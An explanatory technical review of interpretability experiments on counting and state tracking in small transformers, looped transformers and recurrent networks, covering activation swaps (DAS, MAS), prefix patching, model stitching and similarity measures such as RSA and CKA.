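A DAS search can fail because the training didn't find the right rotation. To rule this out, Grant and colleagues also ran a test that requires no search, replacing the entire layer 1 hidden state at a response token in a target sequence with one from a response token in a source sequence. If each response token passed a count to the next, the rest of the target sequence should follow the source's count. Instead, it followed the target's own count in 96.4% of trials with the rotary models, and in 94.9% with the rotary models trained on void tokens.

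Only predictions at later positions can show whether the model passes a count on. The paper's supplement restricts the swaps to "non-terminal" response tokens, which presumably means all but the last. After such a token, the correct next token is R in both sequences, so the prediction at the swapped position doesn't show which count the model used. The score therefore depends on later positions, where the researchers expected no change if the model recomputes the count. They compare the output with all the responses the target still requires, plus EOS.

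The supplement's worked examples don't quite follow this rule. In one, the target has already produced all its responses, so the only prediction left is EOS, which comes from the swapped position. Two other examples list one response too many.

The result is good evidence that these models don't pass a count from one response to the next. It is much weaker evidence about what the swapped vectors contain, especially because response tokens in the rotary models trained on the original task attend surprisingly little to earlier response tokens.

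### What the failed search for Count shows

The DAS search for Count has the same limitation. If the swap gives the earlier target, with three items and one response, a Count of 5, the swapped position still predicts R. The first difference should come two positions later, where the original sequence ends but a fourth response is correct under Up-Down. By then, however, the model has computed a new layer-1 vector from the actual tokens, so it predicts EOS and the trial counts as a failure.

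Every layer-1 vector could therefore hold a count that the model uses at that position only, and the search would still fail.

The contrast between 0.935 and 0.124 also can't show that information was available in the embeddings and lost one layer later. The two searches looked for different variables in different places:

| Variable | Embedding | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input Value | 0.80 to 0.98 | not tested |
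| Count | impossible | 0.11 to 0.13 |

Count can't be in the embeddings, because an embedding doesn't depend on the other tokens. Input Value may well still be present after layer 1, and it would have to be if the model does the sum in layer 2. The edits also differed, since the embedding swap changed only the keys and values of layer 1, while the swap after layer 1 changed the residual stream.

The embedding result is still evidence that the model has learned something close to adding and subtracting. Training sequences never contain an item after the trigger or a response before it. Yet when a swap makes the attention head process a response as an item, the model usually produces two more responses, as the sum predicts, which a memorised list of valid sequences wouldn't explain.

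These experiments also leave out the trigger, T. The DAS searches used only items and responses, and the whole-vector swaps used only responses. Layer 1 could be writing the total number of items into the vector at T, with each response then using layer 2 to compare that total with its own tally of responses. In that case, changing an item's Input Value would change the total, so the embedding swap would work. Swaps at items and responses after layer 1 would fail, because later responses would get the total from T and their tallies from the tokens. All the results above are therefore consistent with a model that stores a count after layer 1 and reads it at every response. Transplanting the vector at T between sequences with different numbers of items would test for this.

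### The attention sum

Grant and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer without position encoding on the simplified task, which has no BOS or T. For a response token's query, the head's output is

output = (s₁v₁ + … + sₙvₙ) / (s₁ + … + sₙ)

where vᵢ is the value at position i and sᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) is the weight before normalisation. With items at +1 and responses at −1, the output reaches zero when their numbers match, which can serve as the signal to stop.

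To test this, the researchers added one more term to the sum without adding a token. They computed s_R and v_R for a response and changed the output to

output = (s_R v_R + s₁v₁ + … + sₙvₙ) / (s_R + s₁ + … + sₙ)

With equal weights, adding a response term after D D D R lowers the output from 0.5 to (3 − 2) / 5 = 0.2, so the model should stop one response earlier. Adding an item term should make it stop one response later. The intervention moved the stopping point as predicted with 100% accuracy.

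In this network, however, the architecture guarantees that result. Without position encoding, a first-layer key or value depends only on the token, so the edited output is what the head would have computed after D D D R R. The query token is also the same, and the model has no later layers where a difference could appear. Any one-layer model of this kind that solves the task would pass the test, however it used the head's output. The experiment confirms that attention can support the sum, but it adds little to what the model's accuracy already showed.

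The formula also implies that the output depends only on the ratio of items to responses. The output is (2 − 1) / 3 after D D R and (4 − 2) / 6 after D D D D R R, and both equal 1/3. The first sequence needs one more response and the second needs two, but their vectors after layer 1 are identical. The model stops at the right time without representing how many responses are left, so a search for Count would fail even if it scored only the swapped position.

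### When one layer does produce a count

A BOS token removes this ambiguity. If it gets the same weight as the other tokens, its share of attention is one over the length, and dividing the averaged sum by that share recovers the difference between the two counts. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) studied how much this matters in *Counting in Small Transformers*. Their one-layer models had to label every token with the number of times it appears in the sequence, so A B D D B B becomes 1 3 2 2 3 3. They used sequences of ten tokens from an alphabet of 32.

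With a BOS token, a model can count by comparing tokens. Suppose a head gives equal weight to BOS and to every copy of the current token, and none to anything else. If there are c copies, BOS gets 1/(1 + c) of the weight, which is 0.5 for one copy and 0.25 for three. A feed-forward block with a single hidden neuron can convert that share into a count. In a trained model with two hidden neurons and 99.9% accuracy, BOS's share varied with the count. When Behrens and colleagues gave the feed-forward block artificial mixtures and changed only the amount of BOS, the predicted count changed with it.

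Without BOS, softmax attention has to use another method. The weights always add up to one, so a direction that all tokens share carries no information about the count. These models came close to 100% accuracy only when the embedding size and the number of hidden neurons both reached about the size of the alphabet. The feed-forward block then has a neuron for each letter that measures how much of that letter is in the mixture. Between attention and the feed-forward block, each letter's count lies along that letter's own direction. A search at this point for one small subspace that holds "the count" could succeed in the first kind of model and fail in the second, although both count correctly one step later. The models show that one layer can compute a count, and that a detail such as a BOS token affects where it appears. They had no causal mask and produced no sequences, so they can't show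 whether a transformer would pass a count along.

Experiments on bracket matching come closer to the task of Grant and colleagues, because the model has to keep a running total. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained one-layer transformers on strings that interleave up to six kinds of brackets. At each token the model had to predict which tokens could come next, which depends on how many brackets of each kind are still open. Probes could recover these counts from the hidden state after the only layer, but Tiwari and colleagues did not claim that the model used them.

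Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, tested this by taking the same kind of hidden state and removing the main direction in the weights of a probe for the number of open brackets. The share of strings that the model got entirely right fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. So one layer can produce something like a running total that the model needs for its next prediction. It may be less than a full count, because a closing bracket is allowed whenever at least one is open, and the model may only need to distinguish zero from any other number. The edited vector went straight to the output, so the experiment couldn't test whether other positions would have used it.

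That makes the bracket result compatible with the failed search for Count. A transformer can recompute a total at every position and use it there without passing it to other positions.

### Evidence in the embeddings, a total after attention

A second study of two-layer, single-head transformers also found signed contributions in the embeddings and traced them to the output. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained 45 models with vectors of 16 numbers. The training sequences were groups of three tokens in random order. One token stood for a cause and the other two for its effects, and each could be positive or negative. An effect matched its cause with probability p, which was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the group's token set.

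To predict the cause, the model has to combine the effects it has seen. If p is 0.8, one positive effect makes a positive cause 80% likely. Two make it 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. Each positive effect adds log(p / (1 − p)), or 1.39, to the log-odds of a positive cause, so two add 2.77. One positive and one negative effect cancel out.

Mohammadpour and Franke split each learned embedding into a part for the variable (the cause, the first effect or the second effect) and a part for its value. Positive and negative tokens differed along a common direction and were further apart where p was higher. This resembles Input Value, except that the size of the contribution varies with the strength of the evidence.

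Attention then roughly averaged the two tokens seen so far. Softmax normalises the sum, which loses the number of effects, so two positive effects gave the same average as one. Along this direction, the model therefore had only three states: positive, negative and balanced.

The model recovered the number of effects at the final layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before the output. The parts of the embeddings that identify the three variables add up to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third. The whole vector is therefore shorter after two tokens than after one, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and the evidence comes out larger. An experimenter who looked for the number of effects along the evidence direction would miss it, because the model stores it in a different part of the vector and combines it with the evidence only at the end.

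To test this account, the researchers added evidence by hand just after the attention step. One unit of added evidence moved the log-odds of the cause by slightly less than the correct amount after one effect, and by more after two, in line with the predicted gain. The model's prediction for the effect not yet shown also moved approximately as Bayes' rule requires. The mechanism was less accurate for combinations withheld from training, where the vector shrank only 67% as much and the models were underconfident after two effects.

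The layer that combined the information from the two tokens varied between models, even though the architecture and type of task were the same. Only one of the two attention layers in each model was useful, and it was layer 1 in 31 models and layer 2 in the other 14. A search for the combined information after layer 1 could succeed in the first group but not in the second, where the model hasn't combined it yet. Failing to find a variable after layer 1 in one trained network is therefore weak evidence about other networks of the same design.

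Even at the right layer, attention carried only part of the information. When Mohammadpour and Franke patched the residual stream's direct path around the attention block, they recovered 47% of the difference between two runs, and the attention output accounted for the rest. The current token's contribution comes partly from its own embedding, so replacing only the attention output leaves some of the original information in place.

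### Counts in larger models

Large language models also seem to encode counts soon after the embeddings. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B model prompts that repeat a word 3 to 15 times. A linear probe on the last token explained more than 99% of the variance in the count from layer 1 onwards. At the embedding, its R² was −0.17, worse than always guessing the average.

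The design guarantees a low score at the embedding, because the last token is the same in every prompt. When the probe is tested on the thirteenth prompt, it can only predict the average of the 12 it was trained on, which gives an R² of exactly 1 − (13/12)², or about −0.17. The high score after layer 1 is ambiguous, because prompts with more repetitions are longer and the probe may be using the length.

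*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives causal evidence from a more natural task, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, places line breaks in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model needs the number of characters already in the current line. A linear probe could predict this count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. In one prompt where the line had 42 characters, the researchers replaced the average vector for that count with the average for other counts, at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only a six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

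This count covers the line so far. Many attention heads each contribute part of it from the lengths of the tokens, and the model doesn't seem to get it by updating the previous token's count. Claude 3.5 Haiku can therefore recompute a total from earlier tokens and still hold it in a subspace where a swap changes the output. The swap succeeds because Gurnee and colleagues measured the prediction at the position they edited, which is where the model uses the count.

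Hasani and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* that, in large models, each item in a list carries information about its place in the count, and that patching can transfer this information to another context. Small counts appear in the lower layers and larger ones in the higher layers. A two-layer transformer has too few layers for such a progression, but a deeper one could extend its count from layer to layer.

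## Small transformers that build up a state across layers

Unlike counting, following instructions for rearranging objects depends on the order of the tokens. Transformers that learn to follow such instructions do accumulate information from layer to layer. In some of them, replacing a single hidden state redirects every later step.

### Composing permutations

Li and colleagues gave models lists of permutations, each of which rearranges a few objects. After each permutation, the model had to predict the objects' current arrangement. They generated a million lists of 100 permutations for three objects, which have six possible arrangements, and another million for five objects, which have 120. In most of their experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model with twelve layers.

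One method these models learned is the associative algorithm, in which blocks of instructions double in length at each layer. The example below starts with three objects in the order ABC and uses three instructions. F swaps the first two objects, L swaps the last two, and R moves the first object to the end. Each cell shows the result of applying the block held at that position to ABC.

| | 1: F | 2: L | 3: R | 4: F | 5: L | 6: R | 7: F | 8: R |
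|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | **BAC** | **BCA** | **CAB** | **ACB** | **ABC** | **BCA** | **CBA** | **BAC** |
| Layer 2 | **BAC** | **BCA** | **CAB** | **ACB** | BAC | ABC | ACB | CAB |
| Layer 1 | **BAC** | **BCA** | CBA | CBA | BCA | CBA | CBA | ACB |
| Layer 0 | **BAC** | ACB | BCA | BAC | ACB | BCA | BAC | BCA |

In the bold cells, the block reaches back to instruction 1, so the vector holds the current arrangement. (Two other cells match it by chance.)

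At layer 0, position 8 holds only its own instruction, R. Layer 1 adds position 7's instruction, F, and F followed by R turns ABC into ACB. Layer 2 reads position 6, whose block (instructions 5 and 6) turns ABC into CBA. Position 8's block then keeps the first object in place and swaps the other two, so the combined result is CAB. Layer 3 reads position 4, which holds ACB, the arrangement after four instructions. Position 8's block, which now covers instructions 5 to 8, moves the last object to the front, giving the final arrangement BAC.

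Other models learned a variant, the parity-associative algorithm. A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise. F and L are odd, and R is even because it takes two swaps. The example has five odd instructions, so the final arrangement is odd, which leaves only ACB, BAC and CBA. The order of the instructions doesn't affect this count, so a model can work out the parity in a few layers. It then uses blocks that double in size to choose among the remaining arrangements.

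### Prefix patching

To find out which algorithm a model uses, Li and colleagues ran it on two lists, a source and a target, that differ only in the first permutation. In a method they call prefix patching, they copied the hidden states for a prefix at one layer from the source run into the target run, then measured how far the prediction moved towards the source's answer. The shortest prefix that restores that answer shows how far along the sequence the information has travelled by that layer. They also trained linear probes to predict the current arrangement and its parity from the hidden states.

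| Algorithm | Shortest prefix that restores the source's answer | What a probe should find |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Grows by one position per layer | The arrangement, at one more position per layer |
| Parallel | Jumps to the whole list after a fixed number of layers | The arrangement, at every position after those layers |
| Associative | Doubles at each layer | The arrangement, at twice as many positions per layer |
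| Parity-associative | Doubles if the two answers have the same parity; otherwise jumps to the whole list | Parity everywhere after a few layers, and the arrangement as in the associative case |

When the parities differ, a swap in a parity-associative model can produce an answer that neither run gave. Suppose the target list starts with R and the source list with F, so the target ends in BCA, which is even. After the first few layers, position 8 already holds the target's parity. Swapping a shorter prefix then brings in the rest of the source's information but leaves the parity unchanged. If the model treats the source's answer, BAC, as "ABC with the first two objects swapped", it will answer ABC.

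The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative pattern and the other matching the parity-associative pattern. Patching and probing gave the same classification for every model. In the parity-associative models, patching placed the parity computation at about layers 3 to 5. By about layer 2, a probe gave the correct arrangement of three objects a probability of one third, as expected if parity has ruled out three of the six possible arrangements. In one of these models, an attention head attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In the associative model for three objects, the highest figure for any head was 3%.

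Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential or the parallel algorithm. The absence of the sequential algorithm is unsurprising, because twelve layers can't make 100 updates at one per layer, while seven doublings are enough to cover 128 permutations. The absence of the parallel algorithm is more informative, because a fixed number of layers would be enough for three objects, yet the models didn't learn that solution. A model that uses an algorithm must show that algorithm's pattern, but matching the pattern isn't sufficient evidence that the model uses it, since the details may still differ.

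Training affected which method a model learned, even when the architecture and task stayed the same. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity version. GPT-2 models split about evenly, and in some cases the order of the training data alone determined the method. Training a model on parity first led it to learn the parity version, which usually generalised less well to longer lists.

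### When a model tracks only part of the state

Shallower models often don't learn the full state. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained three- and four-layer transformers from scratch on similar 100-step tasks. One task used the twelve even permutations of four objects, which fall into three classes of four. From step 17 onwards, a four-layer model identified the right class 99.96% of the time but the exact permutation only 24.98% of the time, about what guessing within the class would give. On a control task with eight states, in which the order of the updates doesn't matter, the same architecture was right 99.26% of the time.

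Beyond the short stretch that these models could track exactly, shuffling the earlier inputs barely changed their predictions. Those predictions seem to have relied on information that doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. Longer training didn't necessarily help. On the task with all 24 permutations of four objects, a model still tracked only the first nine steps exactly after five million updates. A swap meant to locate the exact state at step 50 would fail in such a model because the model never computed that state.

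### One vector that redirects every later step

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can make many more sequential updates without adding weights. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, trained looped transformers to run Mealy machines. A Mealy machine has a few states and a table that gives the next state and output for each pair of current state and input symbol. The model receives the table, the initial state and up to 32 inputs, and predicts the state and output. The machines vary between examples, so the model has to read the table each time.

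The main models used a two-layer block with vectors of 128 numbers and ran it once per input, so 32 inputs gave 64 layers of computation. The right answer for position k first appeared after loop k, which is the sequential pattern with loops in place of layers.

The researchers then paired runs, a source and a target, that had the same machine and the same inputs from position 9 onwards but were in different states after position 8. They replaced the target's vector at position 8 after loop 8 with the source's. In 237 of 256 pairs, the source's original continuation differed from the target's, so a swap that did nothing would count as a failure. In each of ten models, the target run matched the source's states and outputs at all 24 remaining positions in all 237 pairs.

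This is much stronger evidence of a cumulative state than a probe that reads the state correctly, because the later positions evidently use the vector. But something else in the vector also affects the output, since transplants from a run in the same state but with a different history sometimes caused errors.

The result also depends on when the experimenter reads the answers. Zhou and colleagues read position k after loop k. When they instead read every position after loop 32, the whole continuation matched the source in at most one of the 237 pairs per model. Even without a swap, these models had lost many earlier answers by then, because training rewarded only the answer at the last position. Accuracy at that position also fell, from 100% at loop 32 to 61% at loop 33 and 22% at loop 64. Training on one randomly chosen position per example, with the same number of labels, kept this accuracy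 at 99.8% at loop 64.

### Readable answers in vectors that must keep changing

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model can stop updating a position once its answer is correct and stays correct. They saved each position's vector when its answer first became readable and wrote it back after every later loop. Freezing the vectors this way lowered accuracy, while saving only the predictions, outside the network, left it almost unchanged. The table gives the accuracy at the last position for two kinds of model that retained their answers well.

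| When each position is frozen | Trained on one random position per example | Trained with a varying number of loops |
|---|---|---|
| When its answer appears | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| One loop later | 80.2% | 20.2% |
| Two loops later | 99.8% | 87.2% |
| Four loops later | 100% | 99.8% |

This is consistent with the swap, where a vector worked as soon as its answer appeared, because the swapped vector kept changing in later loops and a frozen one can't. The first error is at position 3, which computes its answer in loop 3 using the vectors from loop 2. Position 2 has just reached its answer in loop 2, so its vector is the same with or without freezing. Only position 1's vector differs, because it missed one update after its answer appeared. In the models trained on the last position alone, that missing update reduced position 3's accuracy to 68%.

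Position 3 shouldn't need the state from position 1, since position 2 has a newer one. Old states may have to change so that later positions don't use them in place of the latest one. The models have no position encoding, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the changing vectors may carry information about order or timing. Their experiments don't distinguish this from other explanations.

The researchers found similar behaviour in a published recurrent network that solves mazes. It solved all 32 small test mazes and kept them solved, but it solved none when they froze each pixel as soon as its answer appeared. When they waited four more iterations before freezing, it solved all 32 again. This was a single network with a different architecture, so the result supports the general point but not any particular mechanism.

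### Why a late transplant can fail

The effect of a swap also depends on its timing. Zhou and colleagues transplanted the vector at position 16 in models trained to be correct at every position. When they did this at loop 16, 93.9% of eligible pairs followed the source throughout, but the figure fell to 17.7% at loop 17 and to zero at loop 20. The source vector from loop 20 still gave the correct state and output in every pair, so an experimenter who tried only loop 20 could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the model doesn't store the state there.

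This is partly because position 17 has already taken up the target's state by then. Inserting the loop-16 source vector at loop 20 had no effect on position 17, but the swap worked in 94.6% of pairs when the researchers also reset position 17 to its own loop-16 vector. With the loop-20 source vector and the same reset, the swap worked in only 26.3% of pairs, about the same as resetting position 17 without any transplant. The swap therefore requires both a recent form of the source vector and a reading position that is in a state to use it.

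*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) found the same gap in looped transformers that follow chains of relations through a knowledge graph. The model starts with one entity and applies a relation at each step to find the next. In one design, the current entity moves along the sequence. Swapping the vector at position 5 produced the predicted entity at position 6 in 90.6% of cases and at position 14 in 71.9%, although training covered only 11 steps.

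They then transplanted an early entity to a later position and measured the probability that the model gave to the correct next entity. This probability peaked at 0.650 for a recently computed vector and at 0.038 for the same position's vector five loops later, although the older vector still decoded to the right entity 96.9% of the time. Adding the average difference between recent and old vectors to an old vector raised the probability to 0.698, and subtracting it from a recent vector lowered the probability to 0.031. The model could therefore use the entity for the next step only when another part of the vector had the right value.

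Another design stored the current entity at a single position, the marker where the model gives its answer. The relation tokens held almost no readable information about it. Replacing the target's marker vector with the source's made the model apply the target's next relation to the source's entity, with 95.2% accuracy at step 14. Although the task was the same, researchers who searched only the relation tokens would have missed the entity. Liang and colleagues note that the two designs differ in several ways, so their comparison doesn't show which difference changed where the entity is stored.

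### Why swaps work here and not in the counting models

The two-layer counting models had to handle up to 20 items, while the looped models had 64 layers for 32 inputs. The number of steps affects the solution even within a single architecture. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on permutation tasks and varied the number of loops per token. With as many loops as tokens, a model tracking permutations of four objects solved one more position per loop. It solved two more positions per loop with half as many loops, four with a quarter as many, and about half a position with twice as many.

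Zhang and colleagues' models still worked from left to right, although using blocks that double in size would have taken fewer loops. They attribute the left-to-right order to reusing the same weights in every loop, so depth alone doesn't determine the algorithm.

The result of the same swap can depend on which positions the training signal covers. Zhou and colleagues transplanted the vector at position 16 at loop 16 and read the rest of the sequence at loop 32. The whole continuation matched the source in 72.2% of pairs for models trained on every position, but in only 0.2% for models trained on just the last. Both kinds of model did well when each position was read as soon as its answer appeared, so both had computed the state, but only the models trained on every position had learned to keep the answers through later loops.

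The task matters because it determines whether a model needs the previous state. A model that counts items and responses can add them all up again at each step. A model that tracks permutations or an arbitrary state machine has to preserve information about order, either as a current state or as the combined effect of a block. These comparisons help explain the failed swaps in the counting models, but no study has varied depth, training signal and task one at a time.

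A swap can also fail in a model that has a cumulative state. Halfway through the computation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the already solved positions of one run with those from another. A model for permutations of four objects kept the swapped-in states at least 97% of the time. A model for the 60 even permutations of five objects returned to its original states 99% of the time, because it repairs altered values within a loop. This second model also moved forward one position per loop, so it had a cumulative state even though the swap failed. A two-layer transformer has little room for such repairs, but a deep language model might have enough.

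### Tests in pretrained models

All these experiments use artificial training data, in which every update follows an exact rule and the researchers know the correct state after every step. Li and colleagues started from pretrained models but fine-tuned them on permutations. They leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms for ordinary text.

Studies of pretrained models have so far found something different. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what is in each box, describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". They probed the hidden states at the final word in CodeLlama-13B, a language model trained largely on code. Probes correctly identified which box each mentioned object was in less than 30% of the time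 (chance was about 12%), but correctly identified whether an object was in the box named in the final phrase nearly 90% of the time (chance was 50%). The model therefore seems to collect information about one box when that box is named at the end, without keeping an up-to-date record of all seven.

Tang and colleagues also looked for a sequence of states across layers and did not find one. The box's earlier contents were not readable in earlier layers than its final contents, as they should be if the model applied the changes one after another at the final word. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, gave similar results. Interventions on CodeLlama-13B suggested that the model handles a removal by marking the removed object so that a later step suppresses it as an answer. This mechanism is fragile, and the researchers used it to predict new kinds of error.

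The probes don't rule out every kind of accumulation. A probe that reads one vector can't detect a record spread over many positions, although the researchers also found no incremental states at the phrases that describe each change. If a model first combined several changes into a block, its middle layers would hold the effect of that block, and a probe for the box's earlier contents could miss it. Patching tests for accumulation more directly. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) used it to study how language models handle an exchange of objects, and concludes that most of the update happens at the point where the model looks up the answer.

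Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording explains the difference. Each sentence in the texts names the objects and boxes it affects, so the model can look them up at the end. In a list of permutations, no token names the current arrangement, so the model has to work it out. Lack of depth is probably not the reason, since the models given the texts about boxes have dozens of layers and those texts describe only a few changes.

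## Transplants between different networks

In every experiment so far, the source and target runs used the same network. Researchers also move vectors from one network into another to test whether the two store information in an interchangeable form. The vectors must be translated first, because each network learns its own directions. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights may both store a count, but along unrelated directions. Researchers have to learn the translation from data, and a flexible translation can itself perform some of the computation they attribute to the networks.

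### Model stitching

According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015, when they used a small trained layer to connect two halves of image-recognition networks. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), this layer is an affine map. It takes a vector from network 1 and gives network 2

h_new = W h_source + b

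Researchers usually train W and b to make the combined network do well at network 2's task, and leave both networks' own weights alone.

*KLAS* (2026) explains that if the stitched network stays accurate, network 1's vectors contain enough information for the task, even if their geometry differs from that of network 2's vectors. This doesn't imply that network 1 uses the information, or that the translated vectors resemble any that network 2 produces itself.

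Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that connecting a late layer of one small ResNet, a type of image classifier, to a much earlier layer of another could still give high accuracy. This is a reason for caution about stitching. They suspect that the map learns to produce vectors that differ from the receiving layer's usual inputs but lead to similar results. That would be easy if the late layer already separates the classes. With ten classes, the map would need only ten vectors, one to make the receiving network output each label.

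*How not to Stitch* reports a similar problem with maps trained on task performance. These maps can produce vectors that work despite being far outside the receiving network's usual range, and the resulting scores can fail to show which layers of the two networks correspond. The paper recommends matching the vectors directly, so that W h_source + b is close to what the receiving network computes for the same input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, notes that least squares gives the solution for a simple linear map, while training a stitching layer by gradient descent can give somewhat different results each time.

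Another objection is that stitching can use directions that the source network ignores. Grant shows this by rotating each network's vectors to separate the coordinates that affect behaviour from those that don't. Each coordinate of the translated vector is then a weighted sum of all the source's coordinates, including those that don't affect its behaviour. Suppose network 1 outputs whether a number is odd, but its vectors still contain the number itself. A map can pass the number to network 2, which outputs whether it is above 5. The stitched network will work, although network 1 never uses the number's size.

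This may partly explain why networks trained on different tasks can be stitched together, a result Grant cites from Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025). If stitching works between networks that do different things, its success can't show that two networks work the same way.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that standard stitching tests compatibility in only one direction. Stitching checks whether network 2 can use the vectors, but not whether the two networks treat the same inputs as equivalent.

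### One rotation per network

Model Alignment Search (MAS), which Grant developed from DAS, is meant to be stricter. Each network gets its own rotation, and the swap replaces only the coordinates that the two rotated spaces share. To move information from network 1 into network 2, MAS computes

h_new = Q₂⁻¹((1 − D) Q₂ h_target + D Q₁ h_source)

This is the subspace swap from DAS, except that Q₁ rotates the source and Q₂ the target. If the networks' vectors have different dimensions, each network has its own D, with the same number of ones. An early version of the paper also allows each network's vectors to be rescaled by a constant.

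For example, suppose network 1 stores (count, phase), where phase is 0 while the network reads items and 1 while it responds. Network 2 stores the same information as (−phase, count). Let Q₁ leave vectors unchanged, and let Q₂ turn network 2's vectors into (count, phase). The source is (5, 1) and the target is (0, 2), which means a count of 2 in phase 0.

1. Q₂ turns the target into (2, 0).
2. The swap replaces the first coordinate with the source's, which gives (5, 0).
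3. Q₂⁻¹ turns this back into (0, 5).

Network 2 now has a count of 5 and is still reading items. Stitching would have replaced the whole vector with (−1, 5), which also moves the phase.

Researchers can choose what MAS is trained to transfer through the training labels. They can label each example with what the source would have done next, to transfer everything relevant to behaviour, as stitching does, or with what the target would have done with a different count, to transfer only the count.

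With two networks, there are four possible swaps: from network 1 to network 2, from 2 to 1, within 1, and within 2. MAS uses one rotation per network, trains both rotations on all four swaps at once, averages the gradients, and reports the lowest of the four accuracies. Comparing ten networks therefore takes ten rotations, while stitching them in both directions takes 90 maps, one for each ordered pair.

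### Why training includes swaps within each network

A swap within network 1 works only if the chosen coordinates affect network 1's own behaviour. If the map relied on a leftover copy of the number, as in the odd-number example, moving that copy between two runs of network 1 would not change the network's output, and the score would be low.

Grant found that this matters in GRUs trained on the Same-Object version of the counting task, in which items and responses are the same token. A map trained in one direction could transfer the count from one of these networks to another, but MAS could not. DAS, which uses a rotation, had also failed to locate a single count in such networks.

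Grant illustrates a possible explanation with an imaginary network that has three coordinates. The network counts items along z, then counts responses along y, and stops when it reaches a curved boundary. The third coordinate, x, has no effect on its behavior, but the number of responses left always equals 2z − x. For instance, after five items and two responses, z is 5 and x is 7, so three responses are left. A one-way map can compute this 3, write it into the target's z coordinate and discard everything else. The target will then behave as if it had just seen three items.

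The same trick doesn't work within the imaginary network, because changing x has no effect and changing z without adjusting y puts the network in the wrong place relative to its stopping boundary. MAS would therefore reject this solution. Grant doesn't test whether the real networks work this way.

How well a rotation transfers information also depends on the directions used in training. When Grant trained both rotations but used only network 1 as the target, they were poor at writing information into network 2. This matters for comparisons with brains, where researchers can often record activity but can't replace it. Matching the vectors directly, without training on behaviour, did little better in Grant's early tests on counting GRUs. But those tests used rotations, so they don't show that the more flexible maps recommended in *How not to Stitch* would fail too.

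Grant got closer to full MAS by adding a second training objective. It penalises the distance between the swapped vector and a recorded vector from network 2 that has the values the swapped vector should have. If the swap should give a count of 2, for example, the recorded vector can be one from just after the second item.

### What the stricter test can distinguish

MAS can compare networks trained on different tasks without treating every usable map as a match. Grant trained GRUs on a task that starts with a number of additions and subtractions to perform, then shows the running total after each one. The networks must track both the total and the number of operations left. MAS could align the count in the original counting networks with the number of operations left, but aligned it less well with the running total. Restricting the total to the same range as the number of operations brought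 the scores much closer, though a gap remained. The networks may therefore represent a number differently in arithmetic than in counting down.

Another comparison used GRUs that produced either the number of items rounded to a multiple of three or a number of responses that depended on the remainder after division by four. DAS found a single numeric variable in each type of network, but MAS showed that these variables were not fully interchangeable with the count in the original networks. Finding a numeric variable with DAS in each of two networks therefore does not show that they store a number in the same way.

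MAS only partly solves the problem of ignored directions. A swap that covers enough coordinates can include information the network doesn't use along with information it does. If D selects every coordinate, a swap within a recurrent network replaces its whole state and must succeed, so it doesn't restrict the map. By default, the early experiments swapped half as many coordinates as the smaller network had. Grant acknowledges that MAS isn't guaranteed to remove irrelevant activity, and tries to limit that activity by looking for low-dimensional subspaces. The worst-direction score also helps, because the map has to work both ways.

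### Recurrent networks and transformers on the counting task

Grant applied MAS to GRUs, LSTMs and two-layer transformers with rotary position encoding, all trained on the counting task. Every network was more than 99.99% accurate, which avoids a complication in *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* (2026). That paper compared the same three designs on five other synthetic tasks, but the recurrent networks did much better than the transformers, so differences between their vectors could partly reflect differences in performance.

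MAS transferred behaviour between recurrent networks with different starting weights. It also transferred the count alone between GRUs trained on the main version of the task. For transformers, the early version of the paper reports a score of 0.961 at the embeddings but only 0.087 at the hidden states after layer 1, barely above the score of about 0.08 for a count swap with no effect. Transfer at the hidden states was also low between recurrent networks and transformers.

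Two common measures of similarity suggest a much closer match. Both start with 1,000 vectors from each network, sampled from runs on 300 sequences. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the dissimilarity of every pair of vectors within each network, defined as one minus their cosine similarity. It then computes the rank correlation between the two resulting lists of 499,500 numbers. The result is 1 if the pairs have the same order of dissimilarity in both networks.

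Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares similarities within each network. In Grant's version, it first standardises each coordinate, then puts the cosine similarities for each network in a matrix, C₁ or C₂, and computes

CKA = tr(C₁HC₂H) / √(tr(C₁HC₁H) · tr(C₂HC₂H))

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal, and H is a matrix that subtracts row or column averages. Identical similarity matrices give a CKA of 1. Neither measure needs a map between the networks or changes anything in them.

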